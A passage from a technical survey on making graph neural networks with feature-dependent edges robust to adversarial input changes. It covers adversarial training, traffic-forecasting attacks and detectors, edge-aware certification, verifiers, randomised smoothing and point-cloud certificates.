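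Frozen-edge training replaces $A(X+\delta)$ with $A(X)$, so the network trains on altered messages but never on altered neighbourhoods. In the seven-node example, moving the target by 0.12 causes an error only on the rebuilt graph, so the error never appears during frozen-edge training. This training can also make the network resist changes that are harmless once the graph is rebuilt. Moving the neighbour to 2.1, for example, causes an error only if the edge stays in place, so shifting the decision boundary to prevent that error may reduce accuracy with no benefit on the rebuilt graph.

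A compromise that needs less compute is to find $\delta$ on the frozen graph, rebuild the edges once and train on the result, so that the network is at least trained on edges the deployed system could produce.

The inner attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training. With ten gradient steps, each parameter update takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. Rebuilding the edges adds a neighbour search to every pass. For a cloud of 1,024 points, the search computes about half a million distances per graph, and DGCNN builds four graphs. This is manageable for small clouds, and DGCNN already does it on every ordinary pass. For a very large graph, the search could take up most of the computation, and training would need the same shortcuts as an attack.

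In Jung and colleagues' comparison, training DGCNN on a mixture of clean shapes and shapes attacked with PGD raised its average accuracy under attack from 14.6% to 77.6%, but lowered its accuracy on clean shapes by 1.3 percentage points. Its accuracy was 87.1% against PGD but only 51.9% against the KNN attack.

Hybrid training, which uses several attacks, ought to close that gap. Jung and colleagues trained with the KNN attack, a shape-aware attack called HiT, and an attack that deletes important points. Under the KNN attack, PointNet's accuracy was 79.6% after hybrid training and 68.4% after PGD training. DGCNN's was 52.1% after hybrid training and 51.9% after PGD training, even though the hybrid training included the KNN attack. The changing graph might explain DGCNN's small gain, but so might the training settings. A direct test would train one copy of the network on frozen edges and another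 on rebuilt ones, then run the same rebuilt-graph attack on both.

### Robust to one attack, exposed to another

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, Zhang (2026) attacks models that predict traffic from road sensors and measures how poorly adversarial training can transfer between attacks. The graph comes from the road network rather than the sensor readings, so a false reading doesn't add or remove a link. Two of the five models use attention, whose weights can depend on the readings. The study doesn't cover attacks on the graph structure.

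Earlier defences trained models on attacks that change each reading by a limited amount. Zhang's attacker can report any plausible speed but makes the false readings look like a real traffic jam, consistent with neighbouring sensors and smooth over time. The attack targets a connected stretch of five sensors. The table gives the average forecast error on that stretch for some of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, in miles per hour for PEMS-BAY and in vehicles per five minutes for PeMS-D4.

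| Model and dataset | No defence | Trained on limited changes | Trained on false jams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 |
| STGCN, PEMS-BAY | 47.3 | 45.5 | 13.7 |
| Graph WaveNet, PeMS-D4 | 61.5 | 77.2 | 36.5 |
| STAGGCN, PeMS-D4 | 137.2 | 145.0 | 32.8 |
| STTN, PeMS-D4 | 36.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 |

Across all 15 combinations, training on limited changes reduced the error by a median of 6% and increased it in five cases. Training on false jams reduced it by a median of 55%. Zhang calls training on limited changes nearly useless against this attack. That is too strong for STTN on PeMS-D4, where it did better than training on false jams.

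Even training on the right kind of attack protected against only a narrow range of attacks. The training attacks altered the five target sensors and their direct neighbours. When the attack reached sensors up to three steps away, STGCN's error on PEMS-BAY rose from 13.7 to 34.8. Frozen-edge training could fail in a similar way on a feature-dependent graph, because its training attacks omit the rewiring that a real attack would cause.

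Zhang adds a detector that compares each reading with those of its neighbours and with earlier readings, then gives the forecaster a score for how suspicious the reading is as an extra feature. This lowered the error further in 13 of the 15 combinations. An attacker who knew about the detector and tried to evade it raised the error of Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY from 11.9 to 13.6, still slightly below the 14.2 for training alone. The detector depends on a road map that the attacker can't alter. If the system instead chose each sensor's neighbours by the similarity of their readings, it could end up comparing a false reading with neighbours that agree with it.

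## Proving that small feature changes cannot alter a prediction

When an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. A certificate rules this out by proving that no change within a stated budget alters the prediction. For a feature-dependent graph, the proof must show that $f(X+\delta,\,A(X+\delta))$ gives the same class for every $\delta\in\mathcal B$.

A certificate computed on the original edges proves that small feature changes cannot alter the prediction $f(X+\delta,\,A(X))$, in which the edges stay fixed. In the seven-node example, the model averages the target with all nodes within 0.5 of it and outputs "high" above 1.2. Such a certificate covers any move of the target up to 0.55. This is correct for the fixed graph, but if the model rebuilds its edges, the prediction changes after a move of just over 0.10. The certificate applies to the model that rebuilds its edges only if no feature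 change within the budget can change an edge.

### Certain, impossible and undecided edges

Suppose a threshold graph joins nodes at distance $\tau$ or less, and the attacker can move every node by up to $\epsilon$. The distance between two nodes can then change by at most $2\epsilon$. If their original distance is $d$, the edge between them is certain when $d\le\tau-2\epsilon$, since the attacker can't remove it, impossible when $d>\tau+2\epsilon$, and undecided otherwise.

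The same test works for other budgets with a different allowance in place of $2\epsilon$. If only one of the two nodes can move, the allowance is $\epsilon$. If the budget limits the Euclidean norm of the whole change to $b$, the two nodes share it, and the allowance is $\sqrt2\,b$. If the budget caps the change in each of $m$ features, a node can move by up to $\sqrt m$ times the cap, and that distance replaces $\epsilon$ in the allowance.

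In the seven-node example, suppose only the target can move, by at most 0.04. Nodes within 0.46 of the target will stay connected to it, and nodes more than 0.54 away cannot become connected. The target's two neighbours are 0.40 and 0.45 away and the next nearest nodes are 0.60 away, so its edges cannot change. The mean over the target and its neighbours therefore lies between $(0.96+0.6+1.45)/3=1.003$ and $(1.04+0.6+1.45)/3=1.03$. Both bounds are below 1.2, so the prediction "low" is certified.

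Larger graphs usually have more undecided pairs. If points are spread evenly in three dimensions, the number of undecided pairs at a node is about $12\epsilon/\tau$ times its number of neighbours. With 20 neighbours and a budget of 1% of the radius, that is 2.4 pairs per node, or about 1,200 in a cloud of 1,024 points.

In a kNN graph, the test has to compare distances with one another, and the difference between two distances can change by up to $4\epsilon$. Node $j$ is certain to stay on $i$'s list if fewer than $k$ other nodes are within $d_{ij}+4\epsilon$ of $i$. It can't be on the list if at least $k$ others are closer to $i$ than $d_{ij}-4\epsilon$.

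With $k=2$ in the example, the target's second and third nearest nodes are 0.45 and 0.60 away. If only the target moves, the difference between these distances shrinks by at most $2\epsilon$, so the target's neighbor list can't change for $\epsilon$ below 0.075. This limit is exact because moving the target to 0.925 makes it equally far from the nodes at 1.45 and 0.4.

### Sixteen combinations, five graphs

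If the target can move by up to 0.12, each of its edges to the nodes at 0.4, 0.6, 1.45 and 1.6 may be present or absent. That gives 16 combinations, but the target can reach only five of them.

| Target's position | Neighbours | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.627 to 0.633 |
| Between 0.90 and 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.750 to 0.775 |
| 0.95 to just below 1.10 | 0.6, 1.45 | 1.000 to 1.050 |
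| Exactly 1.10 | 0.6, 1.45, 1.6 | 1.188 |
| Above 1.10, up to 1.12 | 1.45, 1.6 | 1.383 to 1.390 |

The other 11 are geometrically impossible. For example, the nodes at 0.4 and 1.6 are 1.2 apart, so the target can't be within 0.5 of both.

A verifier that treats the edges as independent would check all 16 graphs. In this example, doing so doesn't affect the result, because the graphs with the highest and lowest means are both reachable and the prediction really does change. In other cases, it stops the verifier from certifying a prediction that can't change. For example, moving only the neighbour at 1.45 never flips the rebuilt model's prediction, because the link breaks first. But if that node can move by up to 0.65, its edge is undecided, and the verifier includes the case where the node is at 2.10 and still linked to the target. A verifier that separates features from edges therefore can't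 certify moves above 0.55.

Bounds become much looser if the verifier also bounds each part of a calculation separately. If the target can move by up to 0.12, the sum in the average lies between 0.88 and 5.17, and the number of nodes lies between 1 and 5. Dividing the first range by the second as if they were independent gives a mean between 0.18 and 5.17.

### Verifiers for uncertain graphs

If a verifier lets the features vary within the budget and lets every undecided edge be present or absent, it covers all the reachable graphs, along with many unreachable ones. Its certificates are therefore valid for a threshold graph, even though it does not model the graph builder.

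*Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2024) certifies GCN predictions when both node features and edges are uncertain. An edge known to exist has weight 1, while an uncertain edge can have any weight from 0 to 1, which covers both its absence (0) and its presence (1). The method describes the set of possible features by polynomials in variables between $-1$ and 1, with one variable for each uncertain feature or edge, and passes this set through the network layer by layer. It keeps the same variables throughout, so it can track when two quantities depend on the same edge. This avoids much of the overestimation that comes from computing a separate range for each quantity. Where a step isn't a polynomial, such as the inverse square root of the degree, the method uses a polynomial approximation and adds the largest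 possible error. The prediction is certified if no wrong class can have the highest score anywhere in the final set.

The computation required grows polynomially with the number of uncertain edges instead of doubling with each one. But with three rounds of message passing, the bound on the number of terms grows as the ninth power of the number of uncertain edges. On protein graphs, Ladner and colleagues allowed each normalised feature to change by 0.001 and made some existing edges uncertain. They certified almost all instances in the Proteins dataset but fewer in Enzymes. On Cora, they varied only the edges because its features are binary.

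The same method could express soft edge weights in terms of node features. A squared distance is already a polynomial in the features, and the method could enclose the Gaussian weight as it does the inverse square root. This would help little with a hard threshold, because near the jump the enclosure would have to allow almost any weight from 0 to 1.

An exact verifier can always determine whether an attack exists if it has enough time. GNNev, the tool introduced in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, uses a constraint solver to search for a successful attack. The constraints include a numeric variable for each feature, a yes-or-no variable for each fragile edge, equations for the network's layers, and the condition that some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. If the constraints have no solution, no attack exists. To save time,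 GNNev starts with the last layer and loose bounds on its inputs, and adds earlier layers only if it needs them.

The features and edges have separate limits, and no equation links them. For a threshold graph, one could add the condition that an edge variable is "yes" exactly when the distance is at most $\tau$. This would rule out the case where the node at 2.10 is still linked. The condition is linear with a single feature, but Euclidean distance over several features introduces squares, which would make the problem harder to solve.

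GNNev's limit on the number of edge changes could also help. Each of the five reachable graphs in the example differs from the original by at most two edges, so a limit of two would keep all five while cutting the 16 combinations to 11.

The published experiments test feature changes and edge changes separately. On Amazon, a network used to detect fraudulent accounts, letting username length vary between 1 and 10 was enough to change 29.1% of predictions by a model that averages over neighbours.

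*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) presents RobLight, which starts from an incomplete graph where each pair of nodes is a normal edge, a non-edge or unknown. These correspond to certain, impossible and undecided edges. RobLight computes upper and lower bounds on every feature and tests the allowed graph closest to the original. If neither step shows whether the prediction can change, it picks an unknown edge, tries it as present and as absent, and repeats the process. In the worst case it must try every combination, but good bounds usually stop the search early.

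RobLight covers only changes to edges. Its bounds would remain valid if they started from a range for each feature instead of a fixed value. However, a graph with no unknown edges would still produce a range of outputs, so the search could end without an answer unless it also divided the feature ranges.

Splitting on edges suits a feature-dependent graph well, because each choice restricts where the nodes can be. In the example, one choice can settle all four of the target's possible edges. If the search fixes the edge between the target and the node at 0.4 as present, the target must be at 0.90 or below. It must then also be connected to the node at 0.6, and it cannot be connected to the nodes at 1.45 and 1.6.

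*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents GNNV, which lets node and edge features vary but keeps the edges fixed. Its main application is electric grids, where nodes are buses (connection points) and edge features describe the electrical properties of power lines. It checks, for instance, whether the predicted voltage stays within a safe range. GNNV represents the possible features as a centre plus a weighted sum of directions, where the weights satisfy linear inequalities. Message passing is exact in this representation, and only the ReLU steps need approximation.

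GNNV's exact treatment doesn't extend to uncertain edge weights, because the network adds edge features to the messages, whereas edge weights multiply the messages. But the linear inequalities could describe the flat-sided regions in which one moving node keeps the same $k$ nearest neighbours. If there are few such regions, a verifier could certify them one by one and so avoid impossible graphs.

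GNNV's stated guarantee has a gap. It is meant to cover any change of up to $\epsilon$ in each feature value, but Tumlin and colleagues describe using one adjustable direction per feature, shared by all nodes. If the code does the same, all nodes have to shift together, and the certificate doesn't cover a change that raises the power at one bus while lowering it at another. The omission would be serious for a distance-based graph builder, because shifting all nodes equally leaves every distance unchanged.

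None of the four methods ties edges to features. The next table compares what they vary and the times reported.

| Method | What may vary | Size of graphs tested | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and colleagues | Node features and chosen edges | Proteins up to 238 nodes; Cora, 2,708 | 0.11 to 0.22 s per protein graph with fixed edges, as measured by Tumlin and colleagues |
| GNNev | Node features and fragile edges, tested separately | 18 nodes on average (MUTAG molecules) to 45,954 (Yelp) | With two deletions, 5.1 s per Cora node and 106 s per ENZYMES graph |
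| RobLight | Edges | 18 nodes on average (MUTAG) to 3,312 (CiteSeer) | 0.22 s per Cora node |
| GNNV | Node and edge features | Grids of 24, 39 and 118 buses; protein graphs | 0.2 to 84 s per grid with node changes only |

RobLight is the faster of the two tools that search over edges. Lu and colleagues tested both on Cora, using four-layer networks that sum over neighbours and allowing up to ten edge deletions. RobLight solved 10,826 of 10,832 tasks within the 300-second limit, while GNNev solved 8,122, averaging 23 seconds on those.

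GNNV certifies more graphs than Ladner and colleagues' method but takes longer. With a feature cap of 0.005, GNNV certified 45 of 81 ENZYMES graphs at 8 seconds per graph, while their method certified 37 at 0.16 seconds per graph. GNNV's higher count could come partly from the shared directions, which give it a smaller set of changes to check. When the line properties could also vary by 1%, the share of certified voltages fell by at most 0.2 percentage points.

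### Certifying layer after layer

Rebuilding the graph at each layer makes certification harder, because the edge test must be repeated every time with a bound on how far the internal features can move. EdgeConv, the operation in DGCNN, takes a maximum over neighbours, so RobLight's rule for such maxima fits it well. The output is at least the largest lower bound among the certain neighbours, and at most the largest upper bound among the certain and undecided ones. DGCNN counts each point as its own neighbour, so there is always at least one certain neighbour.

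However, the bounds can widen quickly. In the earlier four-point example, a layer with $\theta=2$ and $\phi=1$ computes $2x_j-x_i$. If both points can move by $\epsilon$, the result can move by $3\epsilon$. After three such layers the features can move by $27\epsilon$, so in the fourth graph two distances must differ by more than $108\epsilon$ for their order to be certain. This assumes that every earlier edge was certain, and an undecided edge would widen the bounds further.

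### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids the edge test by treating the whole system $g(X)=f(X,A(X))$ as a black box. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature, builds the graph from the noisy features, and records the predicted class. After many repetitions it returns the most common class. If $p>\tfrac12$ is the probability that a noisy copy votes for that class, no feature change with total Euclidean size below

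$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the runner-up's probability is at most $q$, then $R=\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(q)\big)$, which can be larger.

The proof compares the noise around $X$ with the noise around $X+\delta$. When $\delta$ is small relative to $\sigma$, the two distributions overlap heavily, so the probability of a vote can't change much. It falls fastest when the inputs that receive the class lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Even in that case it stays at or above

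$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma\big),$$

which is greater than one half whenever $\lVert\delta\rVert<R$. The argument uses only the probability of each vote and needs no slope or continuity. Jumps in $g$ therefore don't invalidate it, and it applies equally to threshold graphs, kNN graphs, learned builders and layer-wise rebuilding.

In the seven-node example, if only the target moves, the model outputs "high" when the target is above 1.10 and "low" otherwise. With $\sigma=0.1$, the model labels a noisy copy "low" with probability 0.841. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.841)=1.00$, the radius is 0.10, which is the target's true distance from the 1.10 threshold. With $\sigma=0.05$, the probability rises to 0.977 and the radius is again 0.10.

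When a graph's edges depend on node features, the system has to rebuild the edges for every noisy copy. If it computes the edges once and adds noise only to the messages, the certificate covers only that fixed graph. The system must also use the vote as its answer, because the certificate does not apply to a single run of the original model.

The main drawback is the number of copies required. In practice, $p$ is estimated from a sample, so the formula uses a lower bound on it. If the model predicts "low" for 841 of 1,000 copies, then $p$ is at least about 0.80 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius shrinks to about 0.085. Even if the model makes the same prediction for every copy, the radius is only $1.5\sigma$ with 100 copies, $2.5\sigma$ with 1,000 and $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000. DGCNN must compute about two million distances for each copy of a 1,024-point cloud, or about 21 billion for 10,000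 copies.

The noise also reduces accuracy, because the network has to recognise shapes after their neighbour lists have been largely scrambled. With $\sigma=0.1$ and 1,000 unanimous copies, the certificate covers a total change of 0.25, or about 0.008 per point when spread evenly over 1,024 points. The noise typically moves each point by 0.17, more than 20 times as far. More noise raises the largest radius that can be certified but makes a clear majority among the copies less likely.

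### Certificates for point clouds

Gaussian smoothing gives a guarantee against an attacker who moves points. *PointGuard* (2021) extends the guarantee to added and deleted points. It draws many random subsets of the point cloud, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. Its theorem holds for any classifier, including DGCNN, which would rebuild its graphs for each subset.

If an attacker moves 10 of 1,024 points, a random subset of 32 points contains none of them with probability 0.73. The graph built from such a subset is unchanged, so its vote is too. At most 27% of the votes can change, so a class that leads every other by more than 55 percentage points still wins, however far the 10 points move.

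DGCNN makes the subset size hard to choose. Each point needs a list of 20 neighbours, so a subset must contain at least 20 points, and in a small subset the lists cover most of the shape. Larger subsets look more like the clouds the network was trained on, but they are more likely to contain an altered point. With 128 points, only 26% of subsets avoid all 10 altered points, which is too few for this simple count to prove anything. Shorter neighbour lists and training on small subsets should make the choice easier.

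*PointGuard* relies on random subsets, so a practical certificate again has to allow for sampling error. *PointCert* (2023) aims for deterministic guarantees, which would avoid this error.

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) addresses changes to the whole shape. Its verifier, 3DCertify, computes linear bounds on the effects of rotating, shearing, twisting or tapering a cloud, and uses tighter bounds for layers that take a maximum. Rotation preserves all distances between points, so DGCNN's first graph stays the same, but the internal features can change and alter the later graphs. Shearing, twisting and tapering can also change the first graph. A certificate for DGCNN must therefore bound the choice of neighbours as well as the maximum taken over them. This may be manageable for a single rotation angle, because a verifier can divide the range of angles into small intervals,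 each with few undecided edges.
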